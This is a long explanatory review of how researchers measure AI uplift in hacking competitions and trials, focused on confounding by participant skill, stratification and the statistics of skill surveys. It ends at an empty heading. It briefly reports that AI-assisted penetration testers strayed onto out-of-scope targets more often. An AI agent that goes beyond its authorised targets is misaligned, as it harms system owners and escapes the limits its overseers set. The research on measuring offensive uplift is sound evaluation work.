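# Estimating participants' skill from their results when measuring how much AI helps in hacking tasks

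## What does AI uplift in hacking mean, and why does skill make it hard to measure?

People who break into computer systems, whether as criminals or as testers with the owner's permission, increasingly use AI models that can read code, run commands and propose the next step. Governments and AI developers want to know how much more these people can do with AI. This is usually called uplift, the difference between a person's performance with access to AI and the same person's performance without it. Researchers estimate uplift from hacking exercises in which some people have AI and others do not, and the estimate is inaccurate if the two groups differed in skill to begin with.

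Many of these exercises are capture-the-flag competitions (CTFs). The organisers prepare vulnerable programs, websites or devices, or set security puzzles, and hide a string of text, called the flag, in each. A player who solves the challenge finds the flag and submits it as proof. In one common format, each challenge, or task, is separate from the others. In another, teams defend their own machines while attacking those of their rivals. Results from separate tasks fit in a grid with a row for each player and a column for each task, where each cell shows whether the player solved the task.

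For years that record served as a measure of skill. Kearns, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Skill or Shortcut?*, explain why it no longer does so reliably. They studied picoCTF, a Carnegie Mellon University competition for students and other learners. In 2026 its top fifty teams tied by solving every task, and the organisers had no direct way to see who had used AI.

### The same person, with and without AI

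Uplift is defined by comparing two results from one person on one task, but nobody can observe both, because a player who has solved a task once already knows the solution. Statisticians call the two results potential outcomes and write Y₁ for the result with AI and Y₀ for the result without it. The usual target is the average causal effect, which *On the definition of a confounder* (VanderWeele and Shpitser, 2013) gives as the mean of Y₁ over a population minus the mean of Y₀. This notation assumes that one person's result does not depend on who else has AI. That assumption is false within a team, since one member's agent (an AI system that carries out many steps by itself) helps everybody, so in a team contest the outcomes have to be defined for the team instead of the person.

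An uplift figure also means little unless readers know what tools the people "without AI" could use. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, count only the gain beyond what conventional tools already allow, so the comparison group keeps its search engine and documentation. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run such studies and found that some comparison groups had only basic internet search, while others could turn to human experts or other software.

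Researchers disagree about the word "uplift". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) prefers "treatment effect" as its main label because "uplift" "presupposes a direction of effect", whereas AI may also leave performance unchanged or make it worse. It also lists conflicting uses of the word: RAND, the research institute, has applied it to any gain in human performance, the UK's AI Safety Institute to what bad actors could do with AI, and OpenAI to the improvement of one model version over another. Paskov and colleagues agree that "human uplift study" is a misnomer but keep it because policy circles have settled on it. Keeping the term seems practical, provided that uplift can be zero or negative.

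Researchers do not fully agree on how to express the size of uplift. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a ratio, performance with AI divided by performance without it. A value of 1 means no gain, and 5 means five times the unaided performance. When the unaided person never succeeds, the ratio becomes infinite, which they treat as a warning that AI has created a new capability. The ratio is easy to understand, but it depends heavily on the unaided success rate. For someone who already succeeds 60% of the time, it cannot exceed 1.67. Gains measured in percentage points are also limited, since someone who succeeds 95% of the time without AI can gain at most five points.

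The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, measured in logits, and they have no upper limit. An even chance is 0 logits, and a three-in-four chance gives odds of 3 to 1, or about 1.1 logits. The table shows people with different starting points who each gain exactly 1 logit.

| Log-odds at the start | Chance of success | Chance after a gain of 1 logit | Gain in percentage points | Ratio |
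|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5% | 12% | 7 | 2.5 |
| −2 | 12% | 27% | 15 | 2.3 |
| −1 | 27% | 50% | 23 | 1.9 |
| 0 | 50% | 73% | 23 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 73% | 88% | 15 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 88% | 95% | 7 | 1.1 |

The logit scale is useful because skill, task difficulty and uplift can all be expressed on it and their effects added together. However, AI may not add the same number of logits for everyone.

### Who has the AI, and who decided

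In a randomised trial, researchers assign participants at random to work with or without AI. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran one at RAND for the UK's AI Security Institute and reported it in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. The trial had 157 participants, half of whom had AI tools.

In a competition, the players decide whether to use AI. Hack The Box, a company that runs online hacking exercises, holds a yearly contest for corporate security teams. Its report *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* says that 54 teams registered accounts for AI agents in the 2026 contest. Those accounts made up only 2.7% of the total, but 33 of the 54 teams finished in the top 100, and 17 of them finished in the top 25. The company cautions that this association does not prove that agents caused the stronger performance. Help Net Security's *The best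 human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* argues that the people who brought AI help were the ones who needed it least.

Giving everyone the same tasks rules out differences in task difficulty, but not differences in skill between the players. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* covers a November 2025 competition in which 120 teams with AI agents and 958 human-only teams faced the same 36 tasks. The company calls it a controlled comparison, but describes no random assignment of teams to the two groups.

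### A worked example

An invented competition illustrates how large the distortion can be. It has 20 tasks and 200 entrants, each playing alone, and half of the entrants use an AI agent. Ability, meaning a person's skill without AI, has a standard deviation of 1 logit within each half. The AI users' average ability is 0.8 logits higher than the non-users'. The true uplift is 1.0 logit for everyone. The scale has no natural zero, so zero here is the average non-user's ability.

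A task's difficulty is the ability at which a person working without AI has an even chance of solving it. On a task of difficulty 1, then, the average non-user stands at 0 − 1 = −1 logit, and the average AI user at 0.8 + 1.0 − 1 = 0.8. In percentages:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average non-user (ability 0) | 27% | 50% |
| Average AI user (ability 0.8) | 45% | 69% |

The difference across either row is the uplift, 23 or 24 percentage points. But the competition produces only two of the four numbers, the 27% and the 69%. These differ by 42 points, or 1.8 logits, and an analyst who mistook that gap for uplift would overstate the effect of AI by 80%. The analyst couldn't spot the mistake by looking at the players, because the two groups overlap a good deal in skill. About one in five non-users is more skilled than the average AI user.

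The gap of 1.8 logits is between people of average ability in each group. With abilities spread as they are here, about 30% of all non-users and 66% of all AI users solve the task, a gap of 1.5 logits. VanderWeele and Shpitser note that an odds ratio for a group can differ from the one for individuals even when skill doesn't distort the comparison. An analyst who compares log-odds from two studies has to check that both describe individuals or both describe whole groups.

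### What skill does to the comparison

Skill is a confounder in this example, since it affects both who uses AI and how well they do. VanderWeele and Shpitser define a confounder as a characteristic that precedes the exposure (here, AI use) and belongs to some minimal sufficient set, meaning a set that removes the confounding when one controls for all of its members but not when one leaves any out. Older textbooks used the term for any prior characteristic associated with both the exposure and the outcome, but VanderWeele and Shpitser show that adjusting for some such characteristics introduces bias instead of removing it. They propose the name "surrogate confounder" for a variable that reduces bias without eliminating it.

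A questionnaire answer about skill is at best a surrogate in this sense. It follows ability loosely, so comparing players who gave the same answer removes only part of the 0.8. Ability may not be the only source of bias, because a player who makes the effort to set up an agent may also put in more hours. The analyst cannot tell from the competition's results how much bias remains. As VanderWeele and Shpitser point out, confounding is mostly untestable without experimental data or strong assumptions. More entrants would not remove the bias; with 20,000 of them, the margin of error would be narrower, but the gap would still be 1.8.

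If the organisers of the invented competition assigned the agents at random, the two halves would differ in ability only by chance, typically by about 0.14 logits in either direction, or about 0.014 with 20,000 entrants. *Planning a method for covariate adjustment in individually-randomised trials* (2021) describes such an imbalance in a properly randomised trial as non-systematic error, which the margin of error already takes into account.

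Measuring skill is still worthwhile, because researchers can adjust for the differences in results that it predicts. *How should covariates be handled in randomized trials?* (2026) reanalysed 50 clinical trials with 29,094 participants. Adjusting for what researchers knew about participants at the start cut the variance of the estimated effect by a median of 13.3% for outcomes on a continuous scale and 4.6% for yes-or-no outcomes. A 13.3% cut is equivalent to adding about 15% more participants. Hacking trials might gain more if prior skill predicts solved tasks better than the usual medical measurements predict recovery, but only with a good measure of skill. According to the 2021 guide, adjusting for something unrelated to the outcome has no benefit and can reduce statistical power in a small trial.

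Randomisation does not show who benefits, however. Uplift may depend on skill, and some decisions based on these studies concern people at a particular skill level. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's danger threshold for hacking, which a model reaches when it gives "material uplift" to a "moderately skilled actor", such as somebody with an undergraduate's understanding of the field. An average over all participants does not show whether a model has reached that threshold. There is little evidence so far on how uplift varies with skill. Aguirre and colleagues saw larger gains among novices than among technical participants, but their uplift estimates were generally not statistically significant. The choice of scale alone can also make less skilled people appear to gain more. In the first table, everybody gains 1 logit, but the ratio falls from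 2.5 to 1.1 as skill increases.

Skill at hacking is also different from skill at using AI. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected little uplift for a complete novice who had never used generative AI, because the novice wouldn't know how to use it. Players who choose to bring an agent have presumably learned to direct one. Even a perfect correction for hacking skill would therefore give the uplift only for people like them, which may be more than other players would get.

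### Asking people, or reading their results

An analyst who wants to correct for skill has to measure it, and the easiest way is to ask participants. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), a study of a live 24-hour CTF, describes a five-minute survey before the start, with questions on CTF experience and earlier use of AI tools. Because players answer before the contest, the AI they use in it cannot affect their answers. But years of experience are not the same as skill, and two people who both tick "intermediate" may be comparing themselves with very different colleagues.

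The alternative, which doesn't require players to describe their own skill, is to treat ability as an unobserved number and infer it from which tasks each player solved. Psychologists have long done this with exams, using item response models. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) explains that these models put ability and difficulty on the same scale, and that the chance of success depends on the difference between them. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, it depends only on that difference. A task's estimated difficulty is higher when fewer players solve it, and a player's estimated ability is higher when they solve more tasks. When players attempt different tasks, the model accounts for how hard those tasks were.

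Estimating ability from results works for the non-users much as it does in an examination. It is harder for the AI users, because ability means skill without AI and they worked with it. In the invented competition, they perform on average like an unaided person with an ability of 1.8. That average could come from people of ability 0.8 whom AI lifts by 1.0, as it does here, or equally from people of ability 1.8 whom AI does not help. Current agents make the inference harder still. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the tasks from the RAND trial to an AI agent, which solved each of them in under an hour with little guidance. A flag won that way may be almost no evidence of the skill of the person who submitted it. The question is whether ability estimated from results can replace what people say about their own skill when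 half of the results were achieved with AI.

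## How have studies of AI-assisted hacking grouped people by skill, and what did they find?

Researchers who study AI-assisted hacking have mostly sorted participants into skill groups instead of estimating each person's ability. They have used broad tiers, years of experience, questionnaire scores, the contest a person entered and even the final ranking. Whether a grouping helps measure uplift depends on when the researchers made it and who decided which participants would have AI.

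### Skill groups in randomised trials

The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned the RAND trial to learn how much AI helps attackers below expert level. Aguirre and colleagues ran it between September 2025 and January 2026. They set three attack chains, each a series of questions that led participants through a complete operation. The chains covered networks, operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Half of the 157 participants had access to AI models such as OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used the models as chatbots and had eight hours, according to Sperisen and colleagues.

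Aguirre and colleagues report separate results for novices and "technical" participants, but they do not explain in RAND's published summary how they assigned people to these groups. Sperisen and colleagues add only that some of the technical participants had a background in cybersecurity. Researchers might group people by job title, degree, questionnaire or test, and the same person could count as a novice under one rule and as technical under another. Comparing people with and without AI within each group is still fair if the researchers fixed the groups before the work began, because they assigned AI access at random. However, readers cannot tell which attackers outside the trial its novices resemble.

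On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants. Aguirre and colleagues are cautious about this difference because the trial was small. If the tiers were equally large and everyone attempted the chain, each tier would have had about 39 people with AI and 39 without. The margin of error would then be about 20 points in either direction for the gain in each tier, and about 30 for the 13-point difference between tiers. The results are therefore consistent with either a larger benefit for novices or an equal benefit for both tiers.

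The two gains could be equal in log-odds, since a rise from 41% to 59% and a rise from 90% to 95% are each about 0.7 logits. Nobody can tell which tier gained more on that scale without the completion rates.

Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI, so completion rates on those chains did little to separate stronger participants from weaker ones. Results on individual questions were more informative. Novices gained most from AI on the first questions of a chain. Aguirre and colleagues describe this as "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to continue, more than it improved their work on every question. If they are right, a study that counts only finished chains will miss much of how AI helps beginners.

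AI may also have saved time. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI than without, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, though neither result was statistically significant. These figures cover only people who succeeded, who may differ between the two groups even though participants were assigned at random. If AI helped weaker novices to finish, those who finished with AI were less skilled on average than those who finished without it, and 2.2 is an underestimate of the speedup for any one novice.

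Half of the participants with AI had the model refuse at least one request, and 40% of those people needed three or more further attempts. The trial therefore measured the uplift from chatbots with their safety restrictions in place, which could be smaller than the uplift without them.

Researchers can also match participants by skill before randomly assigning them, to make the two groups more alike. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this in a study of penetration testing, which means attacking a network with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The researchers matched 40 participants into 20 pairs, mainly by experience of penetration testing and secondarily by experience with AI. They then randomly chose one person in each pair who could use an AI coding agent. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical copy of the network.

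Participants with AI reported more valid findings and reached more of the machines, but the highest individual score went to someone without it. Participants with AI also strayed onto out-of-scope targets much more often, a problem that would not appear in a count of solved tasks.

Matching groups by experience helps only as far as experience predicts ability. With 20 people in each group and a standard deviation in ability of 1 logit, random assignment typically leaves the groups' average abilities about 0.32 logits apart. If the correlation between experience and ability is 0.5, perfect matching on experience reduces that gap to about 0.27 logits.

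Yu and colleagues also ran the agent alone on the network, where it failed to gain a foothold on any internal machine. Some of the people working with the agent did gain one, so their success depended on something they contributed. Success on the RAND tasks would be weaker evidence of what the person contributed, because an agent can now solve those tasks almost unaided.

### Cohorts cut by final ranking

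In the largest comparison, the NeuroGrid competition of November 2025, Hack The Box let teams choose whether to enter as human-only teams or with AI agents, rather than assigning them at random. The contest lasted 72 hours and had 36 tasks, covering nine fields at four levels of difficulty. People supervised the agents, which worked through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to other software. Hack The Box based its results on the teams that attempted at least one task, which were 958 of the 1,337 registered human-only teams and 120 of the 156 registered AI teams.

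The AI teams did better by every overall measure of solving, but the size of their lead depends on how it is calculated. Of the 120 AI teams, 87 solved at least one task, compared with 441 of the 958 human-only teams. Among those teams, the AI teams solved 27% of the tasks and the human-only teams 16%, a ratio of 1.7. Including the teams that solved nothing lowers the rates to about 20% and 7% and raises the ratio to 2.7. Hack The Box's headline figure is 3.2 because the company calculates a ratio for each task and averages them. A task that hardly any human-only team solved can have a very high ratio, and it counts as much as a task that hundreds of them solved.

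The AI teams' lead over human-only teams also varied with the task. Their solve rate was 42.6% on the easiest tasks, compared with 19.1% for human-only teams, and 20.1% compared with 5.9% on the next level. The average ratio between the two groups' solve rates peaked at 3.89 on medium tasks and fell to 2.97 on hard ones. By field, it ranged from 1.68 in forensics, the analysis of digital evidence, to 5.15 in secure coding. Three of the 36 tasks were not solved by any AI team. The best AI team solved 32 tasks, and the best human-only team solved all 36.

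To examine skill, Hack The Box then narrowed the comparison to the top 25%, 10% and 5% of the ranking, and the ratio fell from 3.2 for all teams to 2.84, 2.3 and 1.69. The company treats these cohorts as career stages, with "early career" for all teams, "mid career" for the top 25% and "elite" for the top 5%. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* likewise reports that the advantage narrowed as skill increased. But the "early career" figure includes the best teams in the contest, and an AI team's rank doesn't measure its skill without AI, because the rank already includes whatever help the agent gave.

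The invented competition with 200 entrants can show how this affects a comparison. This time, the organisers assign the agents at random. The two halves now have the same average ability, 0, and AI adds exactly 1 logit for everyone who gets an agent. All the entrants are ranked together by their ability plus any help from AI, ignoring luck, and only the top of the list is kept. The table gives the expected result, rounded.

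| Cohort | Non-users | AI users | Average ability of non-users | Average ability of AI users | Apparent uplift in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Top 25% | 10 | 40 | 1.74 | 0.97 | 0.23 |
| Top 10% | 3 | 17 | 2.32 | 1.48 | 0.16 |
| Top 5% | 1 | 9 | 2.68 | 1.80 | 0.13 |

AI helps all the players equally, but it seems to help better players less and less when they are grouped by their results. A non-user needs an ability of about 1.3 to reach the top 25%, while an AI user needs only about 0.3. The non-users in the top 25% are therefore more skilled than the AI users there, which hides most of the uplift. Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because the analyst selects people by a result that AI has already changed.

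Hack The Box's note on its method does not make it entirely clear whether it ranked all the teams together or each category separately. Separate rankings would avoid the problem in the table, but they would compare the best 6 of 120 AI teams with the best 48 of 958 human-only teams, and these groups may not be equally skilled. If the teams that brought agents were stronger to begin with, they could be stronger at every rank. The ratio also cannot be as large near the top, because human-only teams there already solve more of the tasks. The falling ratios are therefore weak evidence that AI helps skilled teams less, and converting them to log-odds does not make the cohorts comparable.

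It is unclear whether AI teams were faster or slower on average. Hack The Box reports that they were 1.4 times faster across all solving teams and 4.1 times faster in the top 5%. Help Net Security agrees about the top 5% but reports that AI teams were marginally slower on average. The reports may differ because Hack The Box used the median time on each task. An average over all the tasks a team solved would make AI teams look slower if they solved more of the difficult ones.

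### Groups based on questionnaires and contest tracks

For *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, researchers at IBM and William & Mary, a university in Virginia, surveyed 41 of the 95 players in a university CTF before the contest. The contest's AI could not have affected skill groups based on this survey, as it could groups based on final rankings. All 41 players had access to the same AI assistant, so the study has no comparison group and cannot measure how much the AI helped, but it does show which survey answers went with high scores.

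The researchers gave each player two expertise scores. The hacking score combined players' reports of their knowledge in several fields. On this score, 22 of the 41 players were at novice level or below, 16 were intermediate and 3 were expert. The AI score was the number of security challenges that each player said they had already solved with AI. Players who reported high expertise of both kinds generally did best.

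Experience of earlier contests seemed to matter less. Eight of the ten highest scorers had been to two or fewer, and for four of them this was the first. This is not very surprising, since 36 of the 41 players had been to four or fewer. But seven of those eight high scorers rated their knowledge as at least intermediate, so asking players what they knew may have indicated skill better than asking how many contests they had entered.

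Skill with AI appeared to make up for some missing knowledge of hacking. The researchers reported that 64% of players with low hacking expertise and high AI expertise achieved intermediate or high scores, while 85% of those with low expertise in both solved at most one task. These percentages are hard to reconcile with the paper's group sizes, which imply that only three players had low hacking expertise and high AI expertise. The researchers may have used a different cut-off for the percentages. The pattern is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

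Records of the players' conversations with the assistant provide stronger evidence. Players with more AI expertise succeeded in 62% of the episodes in which they worked with the assistant, compared with 27% for those with less. Conversations with people new to AI contained 91% of the errors caused by the model's safety restrictions. If refusals were as unevenly distributed in the RAND trial, some participants received much less help than others from the same chatbots.

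The conversations can also be used to check what players said about themselves. Before the contest, 80% of players expected to work with the AI by trial and error, but during it the most common approach was to paste in the whole task and ask for a solution. Although the players were predicting their behaviour rather than rating their skill, the mismatch is a reason to be careful with other answers on the same questionnaire.

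Alongside the contest, the researchers gave the 17 tasks to twelve autonomous agents, which combined four agent programs with three AI models. The best agent would have come second among the human teams. Tasks that were hard for people were not always hard for agents. About 92% of agents solved one logic task that only 44% of human teams solved, but human teams did better at reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. The tasks' order of difficulty may therefore be different for people who leave most of the work to an agent.

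*AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of contests at CSAW, a student-run cybersecurity event, that focused mainly on how much work people left to AI. The contests had three tracks for people with different backgrounds. Beginners in a course had five weeks to work on 5 tasks, with support from instructors. Most entrants joined a standard track with 16 tasks and ten days, and experts had three months to build agents for a set of 50 tasks. In 2025, the tracks had 29, 265 and 5 participants, respectively. Separate tracks are reasonable for a contest among people of mixed experience, but they make it hard to compare the groups because each had different tasks, time and support.

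All teams in the standard track had to use AI, but they could choose how. The 17 teams that directed it step by step solved 2.7 tasks on average, the 2 that let an agent work alone solved 5.5, and the 3 that combined the two approaches solved 7.7. Xi and colleagues warn that the last two groups are small and that teams may have differed in experience and effort. They also note that building an autonomous agent takes more engineering support or experience, so the teams that chose one probably started with an advantage.

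The averages also leave out unsuccessful teams. Of the 38 teams in the standard track, the comparison includes only the 22 with at least one valid solution. Xi and colleagues do not break down the other 16 by approach. If all 16 had relied on autonomous agents, the average for that group would be 0.6 instead of 5.5. If all 16 had directed the AI step by step, the average for that group would be 1.4 instead of 2.7. Neither extreme is likely, but the comparison can change a great deal depending on which approaches the unsuccessful teams used.

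*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026), a case study at the University of Klagenfurt in Austria, followed a single AI user for almost a year. She was a computer science student and one of the two researchers. She practised with an AI agent on tasks from another contest, then attempted five tasks from the previous year's Austria Cybersecurity Challenge. For comparison, the researchers surveyed 29 people who had tried the same challenge, asking which tasks they had solved and how long they had taken.

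The survey respondents rated their own skill, and 45% chose intermediate, about 20% beginner, about 20% advanced, and 14% expert. They took no test to confirm these ratings, and they had volunteered through the challenge's online chat server. Many of them also used AI, and only 31% had no experience integrating it into their work. The study therefore compares a beginner using an agent with a mixed group who used AI to varying degrees. Schachner and Wachter decline to run significance tests on a single person and instead report where her results fall relative to the group's.

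They conclude, mainly from the student's written reflections, that the agent helped her get started by giving her an overview and some structure. That is useful evidence about how a beginner learns, but it cannot be used to calculate uplift, because nobody measured what she could do on comparable tasks without the agent. She was also an unusual beginner who had never taken part in a CTF but had about six years of experience in operating and engineering computer systems, so another researcher might well have put her in a technical tier.

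### Skill with AI, and comparisons that shift

In the summer of 2025, Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners, who had faced many of these difficulties. The interviewees discussed 16 studies, 15 of them randomised, with a median of 110 participants. Most of the studies were not about hacking, but they had similar problems with measuring people's skill.

Paskov and colleagues warn that participants' skill with AI can become a confounder if it is unevenly distributed and not controlled for. An uneven distribution is likely in a contest where players bring their own agents. A test taken without AI would not measure this skill, even if it measured hacking ability perfectly.

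The practitioners proposed measuring skill with AI during recruitment and admitting only people at a suitable level, or training everyone before the study starts. They also proposed grouping participants by earlier experience and assigning AI at random within each group, or adjusting for skill with AI in the analysis. Some of these choices change what the study measures. If researchers train everyone, for instance, the study measures uplift among trained people, which may be the right figure for determined attackers but not for casual users.

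AI systems may also change during a study. A practitioner working on a cybersecurity study saw a model start refusing more requests after an update, and the team could no longer use the earlier version. Paskov and colleagues note that if an update reaches every participant at the same time, the comparison between people with and without AI can remain fair, but the result describes a changing system. They add that if some participants use the old version and others the new one, they have not had the same help, which puts the comparison itself in doubt.

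People in the comparison group may also use AI secretly. One practitioner expected this to be much more common than cheating in a drug trial, where participants usually cannot get the drug unless they are given it. Suggested precautions include restricted laptops, monitoring, and an amnesty afterwards so that people can admit to using AI and researchers can exclude their data. Undetected use will usually make uplift look smaller, because some people counted as working without AI had its help.

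Even honest comparison groups change over time. One practitioner pointed out that the same participants might perform differently six months later because they had become more used to AI. Ordinary software changes too, and programmers had automatic code completion before they had AI assistants. The practitioner described a "boiling frog" problem, in which each new study compares AI with the tools that are normal at the time and may find only a small uplift, while the total change since the first study becomes very large.

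## How much does grouping people by a skills survey correct?

Stratification is the simplest way to use a skills survey. The analyst sorts players into groups with similar answers, compares AI users with non-users inside each group, and averages the differences. The result equals the true uplift if AI users and non-users who gave the same answers are equally skilled on average.

### The calculation

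The analyst chooses the groups before anyone has seen a result, for example low, middle and high scores on a questionnaire. Within each group, the analyst subtracts the non-users' average result from the AI users' average result. The last step is to multiply each difference by that group's share of all entrants and add up the products:

estimated uplift = Σ (group's share of entrants) × (AI users' average − non-users' average)

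Weighting each group by its share of the AI users instead would give the average uplift for people who chose AI, which may differ from the average for everyone. A group with only AI users or only non-users allows no comparison, so the analyst has to leave it out or merge it with a neighbouring group.

In the invented competition, AI users are 0.8 logits more able than non-users, and the true uplift is 1.0 logit. Suppose all 200 entrants fill in a survey whose score correlates 0.5 with ability among both AI users and non-users. The table shows the average result if the analyst splits the entrants into thirds by score. The last column is the gap, in logits, between the average AI user working with AI and the average non-user.

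| Survey score | Non-users | AI users | Average ability of non-users | Average ability of AI users | Apparent uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 41 | 26 | −0.48 | 0.18 | 1.66 |
| Middle | 33 | 33 | 0.09 | 0.71 | 1.61 |
| High | 26 | 41 | 0.62 | 1.28 | 1.66 |

The weighted average is 1.64 logits, compared with 1.8 without grouping, so grouping removes about a fifth of the error. The comparison is still unfair in the middle group, which has equal numbers of AI users and non-users, because the AI users are about 0.6 logits more able.

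The method does have advantages. A survey before the contest takes a few minutes, and readers can check the arithmetic by hand. The analyst doesn't need a model of the tasks, and can see at once whether some groups have too few people with AI, or too few without it, for a comparison.

### Why part of the skill gap remains

The size of the remaining error depends on r, the correlation between survey score and ability. It is easiest to derive for linear adjustment, which fits a straight line to the survey scores instead of dividing players into groups. If the scores are scaled so that, like ability, they have a standard deviation of 1 among AI users and 1 among non-users, a player who scores one point higher is r logits more able on average. The AI users, who are 0.8 logits more able, score 0.8 × r points higher on average.

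Linear adjustment subtracts the difference in ability that the scores predict, which is r × 0.8r, or 0.8r². The part of the skill gap that stays in the estimate is therefore

0.8 − 0.8r² = 0.8 × (1 − r²).

With r = 0.5, 75% of the gap remains and the estimate is 1.6 logits. With r = 0.8, which would be excellent for a survey, 36% of the gap remains and the estimate is about 1.3. To bring the error below 0.1 logits, r would have to be about 0.94. The derivation assumes that r is the same for AI users and non-users, that errors in the survey are unrelated to AI use, and that the analyst can measure players' log-odds directly.

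Grouping players by score corrects slightly less than using the scores directly, because players within a group still have different scores and the AI users tend to have the higher ones. The table shows the estimated uplift for groups of equal size.

| Correlation with ability | Linear adjustment | Five groups | Three groups | Two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 1.71 | 1.72 | 1.72 | 1.74 |
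| 0.5 | 1.60 | 1.62 | 1.64 | 1.67 |
| 0.8 | 1.29 | 1.34 | 1.39 | 1.47 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 1.17 | 1.29 |

The number of groups hardly matters when the survey is weak, but using only two groups with an accurate survey would waste much of the information. Akers (2010), in *Determination of the optimal number of strata for bias reduction*, notes that researchers who group people by their estimated chance of receiving a treatment have generally used five groups, which seems a sensible default here too. If the survey offers only three answers and r is the correlation with those answers, r already includes the information lost by offering so few, and the analyst should not count that loss twice.

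Real surveys can be coarser than they look. In *SCORPION Cyber Range* (2024), 31 computing students and instructors at the University of Murcia in Spain evaluated a security training platform. 58% of them rated their general computing skills 4 out of 5, 32% chose 5, and nobody chose 1 or 2. *Battle Ground* (2023) sorted ten members of a university CTF team by years of experience and put everyone above three years in a single "advanced" band. A band like that could hold both a capable student and a world-class professional.

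An imperfect adjustment usually still helps. *A general condition for bias attenuation by a nondifferentially mismeasured confounder* (2024) gives conditions under which adjusting for a badly measured confounder leaves less bias than ignoring it. The main condition is that the measurement errors are unrelated to everything else once the confounder's true value is known.

If r is known, the analyst can also correct the remaining error. *A Class of Semiparametric Tests of Treatment Effect* (2016) attributes the formula for this bias to Cochran and Rubin, who published it in 1973, and notes that the correction requires knowing how reliable the measurement is. In the example, linear adjustment with r = 0.5 moves the estimate by 0.2 logits, from 1.8 to 1.6. Since this removes only a quarter of the gap, the analyst can multiply 0.2 by four and subtract the result from 1.8 to get the true value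 of 1.0. But the correction depends on having good evidence about r. An analyst who believed that r was 0.4 would get 0.55, and one who believed that it was 0.6 would get 1.24.

Even a poor survey is enough when its answers alone determine who gets AI. *Regression and Causality* (2020) points out that adjusting for a mismeasured variable can sometimes remove the confounding when that variable is itself the confounder. If organisers lent AI agents based only on how people described their own skill, giving more to self-described beginners, comparing people who gave the same answer would be fair, however inaccurate the answers were.

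### How well skill measures predict hacking

Some of the best evidence about r for hacking comes from GAMBiT (Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats), a US project on whether defenders can exploit attackers' psychological biases. The researchers needed participants who could attack a realistic company network for two eight-hour days, so they screened candidates in two stages. Candidates first filled in a questionnaire that covered years and type of experience, among other things, according to *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiment 2*, a data sheet from IARPA, the US intelligence research agency that funded the project. They then took a practical skills test in the form of a CTF.

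Beltz, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* that 203 of the 269 people screened passed the questionnaire. Of these, 148 took the skills test, 100 passed it, and 61 completed the experiment. Almost a third of those who took the test failed it despite having passed the questionnaire, so relying on questionnaires alone is risky.

*Efficiency and Equity in Screening for Participants in Representative Cybersecurity Studies* (2026) compared how well the skills test and the Offensive Security Certified Professional (OSCP) certificate predicted how far the 61 participants got into the network. People earn the certificate by passing a practical hacking exam. Certificate holders got significantly further than the others. Skills test scores correlated with progress at 0.344 and explained 5.2% of the variance in progress beyond what the certificate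 explained.

The formula for the remaining bias also works for several measures together, if the share of variance in ability that they jointly explain replaces r². If the figures for progress applied to ability, adding the skills test to the certificate would remove only another 0.04 logits of the 0.8-logit gap in the invented competition. The skills test alone, with a correlation of 0.344, would leave 88% of the gap. With 61 people, however, that correlation could plausibly be between about 0.10 and 0.55.

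The correlation of 0.34 is also lower than it would be among everyone who applied. People had to pass the test to take part, so the low scorers, who would probably have made little progress, are missing. The remaining scores are closer together, so luck and other influences account for more of the differences in progress. Statisticians call this restriction of range. If scores follow a bell curve and the pass mark removed the lowest third, the spread among those who passed is about 69% of the original, and the standard correction raises the correlation to about 0.47. That figure is a better guide to an open contest with many beginners, while 0.34 may be closer for a study that admits only vetted professionals.

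Progress was also an imperfect measure of ability. As Beltz and colleagues report, most participants never got beyond the second of 12 stages, so the results could not distinguish between many of them. The researchers had planted psychological decoys in the network for 41 of the 61 participants, and these people made less progress. The formula uses the correlation with ability, which is higher than the correlation with one noisy result. If 40% of the variance in progress came from chance and other temporary influences, a correlation of 0.47 with progress would imply a correlation of about 0.61 with ability. Linear adjustment would still give an uplift of 1.5 logits in the invented competition, which is half a logit too high.

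Some of the GAMBiT researchers looked for signs of skill in personality tests. *Understanding Cybersecurity Skill Levels Through Psychological Measures* (Oh, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identifies the five questions about personality and decision-making that best predicted skills test scores among the 61 participants. The researchers used the answers to sort people into three clusters, whose scores differed significantly. But IARPA's data sheet lists 50 such questions, and in a sample this small the best five out of 50 will seem to predict something even if none of them do. The same five questions should be shown to predict scores in a new group of people before they are used to group players.

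### How accurate self-ratings are

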